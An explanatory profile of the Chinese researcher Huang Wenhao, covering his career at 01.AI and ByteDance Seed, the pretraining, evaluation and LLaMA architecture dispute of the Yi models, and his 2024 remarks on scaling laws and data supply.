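# Huang Wenhao (黄文灏) on pretraining and scaling large language models in China

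## Who is Huang Wenhao, and what has he worked on?

Huang Wenhao (黄文灏) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2023 he joined 01.AI, a Beijing start-up, and led the training of its Yi models, which the company released for anyone to download. In August 2024 he moved to Seed, the research organisation for large models at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. He later ran model evaluation there, the testing used to determine what a model can do and what to train next. Chinese media reported in October 2026 that he had left, probably to found a company.

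The head of a training team has to make most of the important decisions before training starts: how large the model will be, which text it will learn from, and how long the run will last. Few companies can afford to repeat a large run, so whoever holds this job commits a good part of the employer's money based on their beliefs about data and scale. Huang's public remarks therefore carry more weight than an outside commentator's. But he was also an executive at companies that sell models, which is a reason to discount his remarks somewhat.

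### Pretraining and scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Each error leads to small corrections in the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up. Yi-34B has 34 billion parameters. Later stages, together called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and reason in steps.

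Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a run takes. For N parameters and D tokens, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six comes from about two operations per parameter to predict a token and about four more to work out the correction.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the model's error L falls as N and D grow. A usual form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that remains at any size, and researchers fit all five constants on small runs before extrapolating to a large one. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used such fits to find the compute-optimal split, the division of a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest error. They found that both should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 34 billion parameters would need about 680 billion tokens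 and 1.4 × 10^23 operations. With four times that budget, a team would double both the parameters and the tokens.

The rule accounts only for training compute. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so a company that expects many users may prefer to train one on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### From Peking University to 01.AI

Most press coverage of Huang's early career dates from the week of his reported departure from ByteDance. The fullest account is 杨 (2026), *消息称字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏已离职*, on the technology site DoNews. Huang received his doctorate from Peking University in 2015 for research on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. According to *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职* (2026), published by 凤凰网, Phoenix Television's news portal, he also studied computer science there as an undergraduate. The doctorate is not in dispute, but the undergraduate degree is uncertain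 because *Wenhao Huang 0001*, in the bibliography dblp, lists a former affiliation with the software school of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications.

He then joined Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. According to 杨, he worked there on chatbots that complete tasks for the user rather than only converse. Such a system has to recognise what the user wants, pick out the names, dates and places in a request, and keep track of the dialogue. Microsoft used the results in LUIS, its language-understanding service for developers, and in Office, Teams and its Bot Framework. The work predates large language models, but its aim is close to that of the "agents" that AI companies now sell.

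He then joined the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, where he turned to AI for the life sciences. He was technical head of its health computing centre and led a laboratory for innovative applications. Neither post involved training general language models on a large scale. He seems to have started that work at 01.AI.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, set up 01.AI in 2023 through his investment firm, Sinovation Ventures. Its *Company Overview* dates the founding to May 2023. TMTPost's *AI Pioneer Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI Unveils Open Source Model* (2023) reports that Lee announced the venture in March and founded the company in early July. July was probably the public launch, because Lee told the same outlet that the team wrote its first line of code in June. 01.AI released its first two Yi models, with 6 and 34 billion parameters, in early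 November, and by then investors valued the company at a billion dollars. Lee said that 01.AI had leased a large amount of computing power and worked with many Chinese cloud providers, so Huang's team trained its models at least partly on rented capacity.

Sources differ on his title at 01.AI. In November 2023, TMTPost named him as vice president of technology and head of pretraining, alongside Dai Zonghong, who had come from Alibaba and Huawei and ran the computing infrastructure. The October 2026 reports call him a co-founder and vice president for algorithms. *Company Overview* names three co-founders besides Lee and does not include Huang, but this doesn't settle the question because it lists current management and he left in 2024. Vice president in charge of pretraining is the safer description, since it dates from his time in the job. The co-founder title may be accurate, but it appears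 only in coverage from two years after he left.

The sources agree that he was responsible there for pretraining and for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. 凤凰网 credits him with leading the training and release of the Yi series, including Yi-34B and the larger Yi-Large of 2024.

### The move to ByteDance

In August 2024 Chinese media reported that ByteDance was secretly preparing a research institute for large models and had hired Huang and Qin Yujia, a start-up founder. Pandaily's *Former 01.AI Core Member Joins ByteDance’s AI Team Amidst 01.AI’s Strategic Refocus* partly corrected this, citing a person close to ByteDance who said the company wanted to strengthen its long-term research but had not decided on a separate institute. Huang would handle technical project management and planning and report to Zhu Wenjia, then head of the large-model team.

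Huang's first job at ByteDance was not to train models, and no later report describes him as leading a training run there. As far as the public record shows, he last led pretraining at 01.AI.

01.AI responded to the news by telling Pandaily that it had recently adjusted its structure to concentrate on its business, and that senior people in model training and product management had joined from China and abroad. The company gave no reason in its response for Huang's departure. Its later work fits the talk of a change of direction. The milestones on *Company Overview* run from Yi-34B through Yi-Large to Yi-Lightning, then become mostly software platforms for businesses, partnerships with Chinese cities and work for the government of Kazakhstan, including a Kazakh-language model. Binqiang Zhao, who previously led recommendation algorithms at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, is now vice president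 for models.

Huang's superior changed within about half a year. In February 2025 Wu Yonghui, a vice president at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance. Early accounts of the new arrangement differed. TechNode's *former google deepmind vp joins bytedance as seed team research lead* (2025), relying on the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reported that Zhu still led Seed, but that several heads of algorithms and technology had moved from him to Wu. In Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head*, insiders said Wu had replaced Zhu altogether. ByteDance confirmed only that Wu would handle basic research and Zhu model applications, both under the chief executive, Liang Rubo. By 2026 Zhu reported to Wu, which was closer to the insiders' account.

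Pandaily connected the appointment with the success of R1, the reasoning model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A week before the appointment, Liang admitted to staff that ByteDance had fallen short in AI. Its Doubao chatbot had the most daily users in China, but one insider called the language model behind it only average.

Huang was among those who moved to Wu. According to 凤凰网, his main work from then on was model evaluation, and he also took part in recruiting and in discussions of Seed's long-range technical plans. His publications fit this account. dblp lists about forty of his preprints from 2025, and a large share present benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Nearly all the preprints have many authors, so they are poor evidence of what Huang himself thinks.

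### The reported departure

On the afternoon of 19 October 2026, 凤凰网 published an item from an account called 申妈的朋友圈, whose author had heard from people with knowledge of the matter that Huang had recently left ByteDance. According to one report, he would start a company next, but its field and funding were unknown. 杨 repeated the news about half an hour later and named the same account as the source. On 2 November, 凤凰网's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026) attributed the news to the STAR Market Daily, a financial newspaper, and to unnamed insiders. There are therefore fewer independent sources than articles. None of the articles quotes Huang or includes confirmation from ByteDance. The departure is credible because several outlets have reported it and no denial has appeared, but the reports rely on anonymous sources.

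It came during a reorganisation. Seed's foundation-model team had set up four departments in August 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). A fifth followed in October. The department heads' names in the table come from *字节Seed大重组*, a commentary on the Chinese site of TMTPost (钛媒体).

| Department | Head | Work | Since |
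|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain Data | Li Chenggang | Data for pretraining, across text, code, images and speech | August 2026 |
| Horizon RL | Tang Shengyu | Reinforcement learning to raise the model's basic ability | August 2026 |
| Product Posttrain-Work | Qin Yujia | Models for business use and for agents | August 2026 |
| Product Posttrain-Chat | Zhu Wenjia | Dialogue models for consumers | August 2026 |
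| Model-Alignment & Preparedness | Yan Lin | Safety and alignment | October 2026 |

According to a news item on the brokerage site Webull, the heads of the four August departments all report to Wu. Qin Yujia, whose hiring the press reported alongside Huang's in 2024, now runs one of those departments. The table lists neither Huang nor a department for general model evaluation.

TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that ByteDance announced the fifth department on 13 October, in an internal email obtained by the newspaper The Paper. "Alignment" means keeping a model's behaviour in line with what people intend and with safety limits. "Preparedness" means getting ready for the risks of more capable models, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to 吕's *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026).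 The staff come from Seed's existing Responsible AI team and part of the Chat team. 证券时报's *字节跳动设立大模型安全与对齐部门 聚焦Agent安全与前沿风险* reports that they are to write rules for model behaviour, build safety tests, carry out alignment training, develop protective systems and monitor risks. ByteDance told the same newspaper that Seed was the first frontier AI laboratory in China with a separate department of this kind, and that such work elsewhere was mostly part of company-wide compliance.

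郑 notes in *字节Seed单设安全部门* that ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department takes part in decisions to release a model, or whether it can demand further tests or hold back a feature. The department is separate from a data and safety department that ByteDance formed outside Seed in August. Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive, leads that other department, which mainly obtains, cleans and checks training data, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026).

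Commentators have offered two explanations for why Huang left, and both are guesses. The writer in 钛媒体 speculated, without citing a source, that evaluation and management might no longer satisfy someone who had trained a model from scratch, and that the fine division of labour in large companies drives out people with broad skills. On 2 November, 凤凰网 instead linked his exit to the new safety department, whose duties now included safety testing and cooperation with outside evaluators. On this reading, evaluation was changing from a single post into a function spread over several teams.

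The published facts give this second explanation little support. The new department is responsible for safety, whereas Huang's job was to evaluate Seed's models in general, and none of the reports names a successor. It is also unclear whether he left before or after ByteDance announced the department on 13 October, because the reports of 19 October said only that he had left "recently".

### Other exits and the market for founders

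Huang was one of many to leave. TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance’s Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025) reported that Qiao Siyuan, a language-model researcher who had followed Wu from Google in early 2025, left for Meta before the end of that year. Jiang Lu, who had led research on video generation, had already gone to Apple, and Tian Zhi had left the same visual-model team. GMT8 Press' *ByteSeed has seen another core member leave* (2025) reported that seven core researchers left in 2025, but that figure comes from a single news flash.

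The most senior recent case is Zhou Chang, who reported to Wu and had at various times overseen multimodal interaction, image and video generation, world models (systems that predict how a scene will change) and robotics. According to 凤凰网's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026), the outlet Z Finance reported on 31 October 2026 that Zhou had left to found a company in "physical AI", which applies such models to machines that act in the real world, with backing from a leading dollar-denominated fund. Five days earlier, a person close to ByteDance had said that Zhou had not left. Zhou's responsibilities had shrunk in the second half of 2026 as more of the work passed to a younger colleague, Zeng Yan. The reports on Huang contain no comparable detail about his last months at the company.

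If Huang does found a company, he will find it harder to raise money than he would have a year earlier. 张 (2026), in *字节掘金者*, an article on investors who pursue ByteDance staff, counted 70 to 80 founders who had left the company since January 2023 and raised about 18 billion yuan in total. But the first round for a founder who had been a director there had fallen from at least 4 million dollars to 2 million within a year. One investor said that funds now check whether founders truly want to start a company or are leaving because things went badly at ByteDance. Researchers from Seed are still considered the most valuable recruits, provided they did hands-on work on algorithms. An investor could question whether Huang did, since his known duties at Seed were planning, evaluation and recruiting, though he could point to the Yi models in response. As of early December 2026, no company of his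 had appeared in the news.

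## How were the Yi models trained, and how good were they?

01.AI published its fullest account of the Yi models, *Yi* (Young, Chen and colleagues, 2024), in March 2024, four months after the first release. The paper describes the whole process from collecting web pages to running the finished chatbot. Huang and Dai Zonghong, who ran the computing infrastructure, are both authors. The version posted in January 2025 lists 31 authors. The team listed its members alphabetically and stated that all had contributed equally, so readers can't tell from the paper who made which decision. As head of pretraining, Huang was responsible for much of the work described below, but the team made the choices.

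### Cleaning the text

The team assumed that a standard architecture would become capable if it was trained on enough good text, so they changed little in the model's design and concentrated on the data.

The raw data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team first used existing software, CCNet, to identify each page's language and score how predictable its text was. It then applied fixed rules to remove garbled text, pages from blocklisted addresses or with blocklisted words, pages of unsuitable length, and pages with too many symbols, broken lines or repeated passages. The team set the cut-offs using statistics from large samples of documents. It also masked personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

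Rules of this kind worked less well on Chinese pages, which contained more pornography and gambling than the rest of the archive. So the team added four automatic scorers:

- A perplexity scorer discarded pages whose wording a small language model predicted much worse than average, which is often a sign of broken or unnatural text.
- A quality scorer, which had learned to recognise pages similar to Wikipedia, removed those that fell below its standard.
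- A coherence scorer found pages made of unrelated sentences or paragraphs. The team split these up for further analysis or dropped them.
- A safety scorer removed violence, pornography and political propaganda.

Next, the team grouped the remaining pages by meaning and labelled the groups by quality. This let the team throw out poor material that had passed the page-by-page tests, and the labels helped it decide how much of each kind of text to include.

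The team then removed duplicates. A method called MinHash reduced each document to a short list of numbers, so the team could find near-identical documents without comparing every pair in full. A second pass removed identical passages inside otherwise different documents. Finally, the team sorted pages by topic and kept fewer of the less useful ones, mostly advertisements. This left 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese.

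Young and colleagues write that they would rather have 3 trillion carefully processed tokens than 10 trillion without extensive filtering. The reasoning is that a training run has a fixed budget, and spam or repeated text uses up some of it while teaching the model little. They say their pipeline removed a much larger share of text than CCNet and other published pipelines did, and they believe this was key to the result.

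The belief is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it directly. That would require training two models of the same size, one on the filtered text and one on the raw text. The paper instead notes that Yi-34B and Alibaba's Qwen-14B usually beat the much larger Falcon-180B, whose data were "presumably" worse, but those models differ in many other ways too. It also acknowledges that the team could not try many versions of such a complicated pipeline, which may have room for improvement.

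### Why 34 billion parameters

The team trained two models on this text, Yi-6B and Yi-34B. For the larger one, the usual estimate of training compute gives

C ≈ 6 × (34 × 10^9) × (3.1 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about 91 tokens per parameter, or some 4.5 times the 20-token rule. Young and colleagues put the compute-optimal amount for their model higher than the rule does, at around 1 trillion tokens, or 29 per parameter, but did not show how they got that figure. They deliberately overtrained the model by either standard.

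Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 73 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would probably have predicted text slightly better, but running it would have taken about 146 billion operations per token, against 68 billion for Yi-34B.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out when this trade pays off. They held the quality of the model fixed and looked for the size N that minimises the total

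6 × N × D_train + 2 × N × D_use

where D_use is the number of tokens the model will process for its users. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30B model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use. The cheapest choice is a 13.6B model trained on 2.84 times as much data. Training it takes about 29 percent more compute, but the total over its lifetime falls by 28 percent. The developer has to guess the demand in advance, and if few people use the model, the extra training is wasted.

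The method also depends on small models continuing to learn from more data. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to test this and found that they kept learning, even at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model. Gains at such extreme ratios were smaller than the usual formula predicts, but Yi-34B was trained on only 91 tokens per parameter.

01.AI chose a size of 34 billion parameters mainly because of memory limits. The team wanted a model that was large enough to reason well but could still run on a consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB. A 34B model's parameters take up 68 GB at the usual 16 bits each, but 17 GB when rounded to 4 bits. A 70B model would need 35 GB even at 4 bits. 01.AI's project page, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, lists a minimum of 20 GB for the compressed chat model and 72 GB for the full one.

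Young and colleagues report almost no loss from compression. In their own tests, the 4-bit chat model, which needs less than a third of the memory, did slightly worse than the uncompressed one. Its score fell from 73.5 to 72.4 percent on MMLU, a broad exam in many subjects, and from 76.0 to 74.0 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

### Fine-tuning, long documents and a deeper model

To turn the base model into a chatbot, the team fine-tuned it on fewer than 10,000 example dialogues. Its engineers wrote or checked every one and revised them repeatedly in response to user feedback. Other developers at the time used hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, too many to check by hand. In preliminary experiments, Young and colleagues found that a small hand-made set gave better results than several hundred thousand examples from public collections.

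The small set also let the team try many mixtures, because training took only 300 steps of 64 examples each, or about two passes through the data. For each skill, such as mathematics or creative writing, the team tested shares of the data from the full amount down to one sixty-fourth and kept the share that did best on its validation tests and human ratings.

The team trained the base models on passages of 4,096 tokens. To extend this to 200,000, they adjusted how the model encodes each token's position, so that it could tell distant positions apart, and then continued pretraining on about 5 billion tokens (elsewhere the paper gives 10 billion). The extra text included long documents, mostly books, and artificial questions whose answers began by repeating the relevant paragraph. Because so little training was enough, the team concluded that the base model could already use distant text and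 that the extra training only brought out this ability.

Their main evidence was the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one planted sentence in a long document, though they considered this task relatively easy. According to 01.AI's project page, Yi-34B-200K's score rose from 89.3 percent to 99.8 percent after an update in March 2024.

Yi-34B did less well on harder tests. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Nvidia, tested 17 models on 13 kinds of task, including finding several items among decoys, following chains of variables and counting frequent words. It counted a length as "effective" if the model still scored above 85.6 percent, the score of the small Llama 2 model on short texts. Yi-34B scored 93.3 percent at 4,000 tokens, 87.5 at 32,000 and 77.3 at 128,000, so its effective length was 32,000 tokens, about a sixth of the advertised figure.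 In one counting task at 128,000 tokens, it copied more than 80 percent of its output from the worked example in the prompt.

Most of its competitors had the same problem. At 128,000 tokens, Yi-34B still did better than two newer and larger models, Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 66.6, and Qwen2 72B, which scored 53.7. Hsieh and colleagues caution that they could not verify how well their artificial tasks represent real work. Extending the context to 200,000 tokens was an achievement by the standards of 2024, but being able to retrieve a sentence from a text of that length did not mean that the model could reason over the whole text.

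The team made a third model, Yi-9B, by adding layers to Yi-6B. It duplicated 16 of the original 32 layers, all from the middle of the network, choosing those whose output was almost the same as their input. Because duplicating such layers changes little at first, the enlarged model scored 63.0 on MMLU before further training, against 63.2 for the original. The team then trained it on another 800 billion tokens, most of them newly collected, with more code towards the end. Scores rose to 68.4 on MMLU, from 32.5 to 52.3 on GSM8K, and from 15.9 to 39.0 on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs.

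It is unclear how much of this came from the added depth, because the original Yi-6B was not trained on the same new data for comparison. The data clearly mattered for programming, since Yi-9B beat even Yi-34B on HumanEval.

### Results

The table gives the main scores, in percent, that Young and colleagues reported for the base model. C-Eval consists of Chinese exam questions, and BBH consists of difficult reasoning tasks.

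| Model | MMLU | C-Eval | BBH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 81.4 | 54.3 | 67.2 | 23.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.7 | 50.1 | 64.9 | 56.8 | 31.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 66.7 | 72.1 | 53.4 | 61.3 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.1 | 52.5 | 70.1 | 57.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4 | 83.0 | 69.9 | 86.7 | 92.0 | 67.0 |

Yi-34B was strong on knowledge, especially in Chinese, where it beat GPT-4. It was weak on difficult reasoning and weaker still on code. "Yi: Open Foundation Models by 01.AI" explains that large amounts of mathematics and code were left out of pretraining because later training could add those skills, and Yi-9B's results support this. The scores come partly from 01.AI's own tests and partly from other developers' publications. The paper warns that differences in prompts alone can change results considerably, so small gaps in the table mean little.

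01.AI relied on outside rankings to evaluate its chat model, including Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. In December 2023 Yi-34B-Chat had a rating of 1110, compared with 1117 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1077 for Llama 2 70B and 1243 for GPT-4 Turbo. At these ratings, users would prefer Yi's answer to GPT-3.5's about half the time and to GPT-4 Turbo's about a third of the time. Yi matched GPT-3.5, as 01.AI claimed, in users' preferences and general knowledge, but not in programming.

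Both models learned from the same text, so comparing them also showed the effect of size. Yi-34B beat Yi-6B by 13 points on MMLU and by 35 on GSM8K. The Yi paper concluded that reasoning depends strongly on size when the data stay the same, and that larger models trained on well-prepared data would be better still. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, though many other developers had found the same.

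In its model database, the research group Epoch AI gives Yi-34B a score of 117 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4, which came out eight months earlier, has 126. Yi-34B ranked fifth of the 33 models tracked at its release, so it was close to the frontier for a model anyone could download. By October 2026, three years later, it had fallen to 206th of 253, and the best model scored 169.

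### The dispute over LLaMA

Within days of the release, a developer with the username ehartford wrote to the team on Hugging Face, the site where 01.AI had posted the model. He noted that Yi had exactly the architecture of Meta's Llama, except that two tensors (named blocks of parameters) had different names. He praised the model and asked 01.AI to restore the usual names so that software written for Llama would work with it.

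Richard Lin, the Yi team's open-source director, agreed and apologised. He explained that the team had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back. By then it had become a scandal in the Chinese press. TechNode (2023) reported that 01.AI told Chinese outlets its design was based on the proven structure of GPT and drew on the industry's best public results. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*, the company denied intending to hide where the design came from. Hartford told the newspaper that developers often share architectures and that models with the same architecture can have completely different training data.

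In the discussion, a user named JosephusCheung argued that Meta's licence covered Llama's code as well as its parameters and prohibited developers from using either to improve a competing model. If so, 01.AI would have to accept Meta's conditions or stop using the code. A developer of Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, replied that the library's version of the Llama code was not subject to Meta's licence. JosephusCheung later asked 01.AI, in *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, to clarify its ownership of models derived from Yi, and was told that Yi explicitly used Llama's architecture but was not derived from Llama.

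"Trained from scratch" means that the team started with untrained parameters and set them through its own pretraining, instead of continuing from parameters that Meta had trained. It does not mean that the team invented the architecture, and *Yi* states that the code is based on Llama's implementation. Nobody in the Hugging Face discussion presented evidence that Yi contained Llama's parameters, and one participant pointed out that Yi's vocabulary was twice as large as Llama's.

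The New York Times repeated the accusation in February 2024, writing that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, replied that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face discussion. Researchers outside Meta had invented the parts that set Llama 2 apart from the original Transformer of 2017. Google researchers had introduced two of them, and a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology, had introduced the method for encoding positions. Meta had also disclosed almost nothing about its training data and had not released its training software, so 01.AI had to build its own dataset and software.

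EleutherAI's argument is convincing on the technical question, so the data pipeline is the better measure of what Huang's team contributed. The complaint about attribution is still fair. An entrepreneur in Hangzhou compared giving such credit to citing a research paper, and 01.AI now thanks the Llama community on its project page and states there that Yi has the same architecture as Llama.

### Yi-1.5 and Yi-Large

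01.AI released Yi-1.5 in May 2024, about three months before Huang's move to ByteDance became public. According to the model card, *Yi-1.5-34B-Chat*, the team continued pretraining the original models on another 500 billion tokens, for a total of 3.6 trillion, and improved their coding, mathematics and reasoning. This fits the team's earlier view that the models could still learn from more data. But the team departed sharply from its earlier fine-tuning method, using 3 million examples, too many for engineers to check by hand, instead of fewer than 10,000. The card gives no reason for the change, but the change suggests that the small hand-made set suited a first chatbot better than a model meant for a wide range of technical tasks.

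Yi-Large, from the same month, was a closed model with on the order of 100 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Yi-Large Model Card* describes it as dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters to process every token, and as equal to GPT-4 and Claude 3 overall. Its place in Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes, gave some support to the claim of equality. According to Wenxuecity, a Chinese-language website, Kai-Fu Lee told reporters on a call that the model had come seventh overall. 01.AI did not release Yi-Large's parameters, so outsiders could not examine it as they had Yi-34B.

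## What has he said about scaling laws, data and limited computing power?

Few of Huang's own statements on these questions are readily available. Those discussed here all come from one online press call in May 2024, which 01.AI held to announce Yi-Large's seventh place in Chatbot Arena. Kai-Fu Lee spoke most, and Huang answered several questions as head of model training. Wenxuecity carried a partial transcript. Both men were promoting a product, and Huang kept his answers on method short.

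### Whether scaling still pays

A reporter asked whether competing on parameter counts still made sense when some companies were turning to small models. Huang said 01.AI would keep building larger models because its mission was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He said the company believed in the scaling law, and he expected its models to become gradually more intelligent as they grew or used more compute.

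He gave no figures, but the usual scaling-law formula shows how gradual the improvement is. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, including α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, a model with Yi-34B's parameters and training tokens has a predicted error of

L = 1.69 + 0.11 + 0.13 = 1.93

Here 1.69 is the floor, 0.11 comes from the model's limited size and 0.13 from its limited data. Ten times the compute, divided equally between parameters and tokens, lowers the total to 1.86, and a hundred times lowers it to 1.81. Each tenfold increase removes about 30 percent of the remaining error above the floor, so each gain is smaller than the last. DeepMind fitted these constants to its own models and text, so they show the shape of the curve but not Yi's actual error.

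A small drop in error can still matter a lot. The same formula gives Yi-6B and Yi-34B errors that differ by less than 0.09, yet the larger model scored 35 points higher on school math problems. A company can't use the formula to work out what such an improvement is worth to customers.

Lee addressed that commercial question in his answer to the same reporter. He described a trade-off between how strong a model an application needs and how much its users can pay. He expected customers to buy the largest models for the hardest problems, such as scientific discovery, while simple customer service needed only small ones. 01.AI intended to offer both.

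Lee became more sceptical within months. According to Sun (2024) in TMTPost, he said in December 2024 that scaling laws still held but brought smaller returns, partly because data were limited. 01.AI was shifting its attention from training compute to inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions. LongPort, a brokerage site, quotes him as saying in January 2025 that the scaling law was slowing and that the company had gone from believing in it to doubting it in only a year.

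Lee's later doubts don't refute what Huang said. A "slowing" scaling law can mean that each improvement takes more computing power than the last, which the formula has always predicted, or that large models are doing worse than the formula predicts. Only the second would count against Huang, and it isn't clear from Lee's quoted remarks which he meant. Lee's other complaints were about money and chips. ByteDance, which has far more of both, reportedly planned a model with 5 trillion parameters in 2026.

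### Good data, and how much is left

Another reporter asked whether AI developers were running out of training data. Huang said 01.AI had not run into that problem. He estimated that its data could still grow by one or two orders of magnitude, and that recent findings on multimodal data could add another one or two. He said the work was under way but would not disclose how it was done.

He didn't say what amount he was starting from. If it was the 3.1 trillion tokens used for Yi-34B, his estimate comes to between 31 and 310 trillion tokens without multimodal data, and between 310 trillion and 31 quadrillion with it.

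Within a year, another Chinese company had come close to the low end of the first range. Xiaomi's report *MiMo* (2025) describes a model with only 7 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens, eight times Yi-34B's total and nearly 3,600 tokens per parameter. This only partly supports Huang's short-term optimism. A training total can include repeated text or text generated by other models, so it doesn't measure how much good human writing is left.

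Huang's answer doesn't specify where the additional data would come from. The Yi team had thrown away most of its raw web text, so it could have got more data immediately by relaxing its filters, but quality would have fallen. New sources or better methods of recovering text would not have that drawback. Huang is less likely to have meant looser filters, because he emphasized quality elsewhere in the call.

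Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up ModelBest were less optimistic two years later. In *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI* (2026), they argue that adding more data increasingly runs into limits of availability, cost and training efficiency. They want models to actively help manage the data used to train later models. Huang's next employer, ByteDance Seed, had a similar concern. Its research topics page, *LLM*, lists large-scale synthetic data (text generated by models) as a way to overcome the slow growth of natural text, but nothing connects the page's wording to Huang.

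These later accounts concern the whole field, whereas Huang was speaking about what one start-up could still collect in 2024, so both can be right, although his upper figures remain unproven. A company that has used 3 trillion tokens may have plenty left to find, even if one that has used 25 trillion does not.

More data would also have helped 01.AI less than the large multiples suggest. In the formula above, ten times as much text lowers a 34-billion-parameter model's error from 1.93 to 1.87. Even unlimited text would lower it only to 1.80, because the part of the error due to the model's size would remain. To benefit from much more data, 01.AI would have needed larger models and the compute to train them.

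The multimodal part of the estimate is the least certain. Video and images can supply enormous numbers of tokens, but a model may learn less from a video token than from a textbook token. When a reporter asked whether models that handle text, sound and images together, like OpenAI's new GPT-4o, were now the settled direction, Lee said he believed they were, but Huang said experiments still had to settle the question. He wanted to know whether learning both to understand and to generate such material raised the limit of a model's intelligence, and whether a multimodal model could go beyond a text model. He said early results were promising and he believed the answer would be yes.

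Huang's most concrete example of good data was Ruozhiba, a Chinese web forum known for absurd questions and wordplay. When a reporter mentioned that training the open Yi-34B on the forum's posts had worked remarkably well, Huang said that the idea had come from 01.AI and that an intern had carried it out with outside research institutions. He said his data team was always trying unusual ideas to improve the quality and diversity of its data.

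Trick questions may be useful because a model can't answer them by repeating a familiar phrase and has to identify the false assumption or double meaning. The example supports Huang's view that variety matters, but one forum is too small compared with a pretraining dataset to be evidence about whether text will run out.

Huang said 01.AI had not specially optimised Yi-Large for programming because its analysis of user needs showed that coding was not a very common use. He said people with highly specialised programming tasks would choose a specialised model, and that 01.AI had one for rewriting, completing and continuing code, which it planned to release. He was pleasantly surprised that Yi-Large did well at coding anyway.

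This judgement looks worse now than when he made it. Programming has become one of the main uses of language models, and code is also valuable training material because a computer can check whether it works. Xiaomi's team collected 130,000 mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers for the later training of *MiMo*. Huang was describing 01.AI's users in 2024, when models were much worse at programming, and their demand was a poor guide to what people would want from better models.

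### From small runs to large ones

When asked how 01.AI had caught up so quickly, Huang said the team had spent a long time on data quality and scaling laws before releasing its first model. Once those foundations were in place, he said, making the models larger went very smoothly. He also claimed that every decision 01.AI had made about training had been correct.

He was alluding to the usual practice of fitting a scaling law to small runs before planning an expensive one. During the expensive run, a team can also compare the actual error with the error the law predicted, which may help them spot a fault early.

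The forecast is accurate only if the fit is. Suppose the small runs give β = 0.28, but the true value is 0.25. For a hundredfold increase in data, the formula predicts that the error due to limited data will fall to 28 percent of its starting value, but it will really fall to 32 percent. This mistake grows with the difference in scale between the small runs and the large one.

In *Predictable Scale (Part II)*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Li, Zheng and colleagues write that findings from small experiments often fail to carry over to full-sized systems. The usual formula may be part of the reason. It has separate terms for parameters and data, so under it, doubling the data lowers the error by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Li and colleagues mapped how error varies with parameters and data together. Their law, Farseer, fits the measured errors significantly better than DeepMind's.

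If Huang's account of a smooth scale-up is accurate, 01.AI did something difficult. Outsiders can't check it, because he gave no forecasts to compare with results. His claim that every decision was correct is best read as salesmanship. When the reporter asked which technical problem 01.AI most needed to solve before its planned Yi-X-Large could reach GPT-4's level with limited compute, Huang named none.

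He was relying on the same approach for multimodal models. He said 01.AI had a small one with essentially the same functions as GPT-4o and mostly needed to scale it up. However, results from small models often don't hold at larger scale.

### Competing with few chips

Lee gave the figures on 01.AI's compute in the call. He said the company had about 5 percent of the computing power of Google or OpenAI, the same share as a year earlier. It had used less than a tenth of their compute for training, and its models were less than a tenth of the size. Its model and infrastructure teams together had fewer than 100 people, compared with 2,000 at Google and 1,000 at OpenAI. Neither rival had published the size of its best models, so his comparison of model sizes was at best an informed guess.

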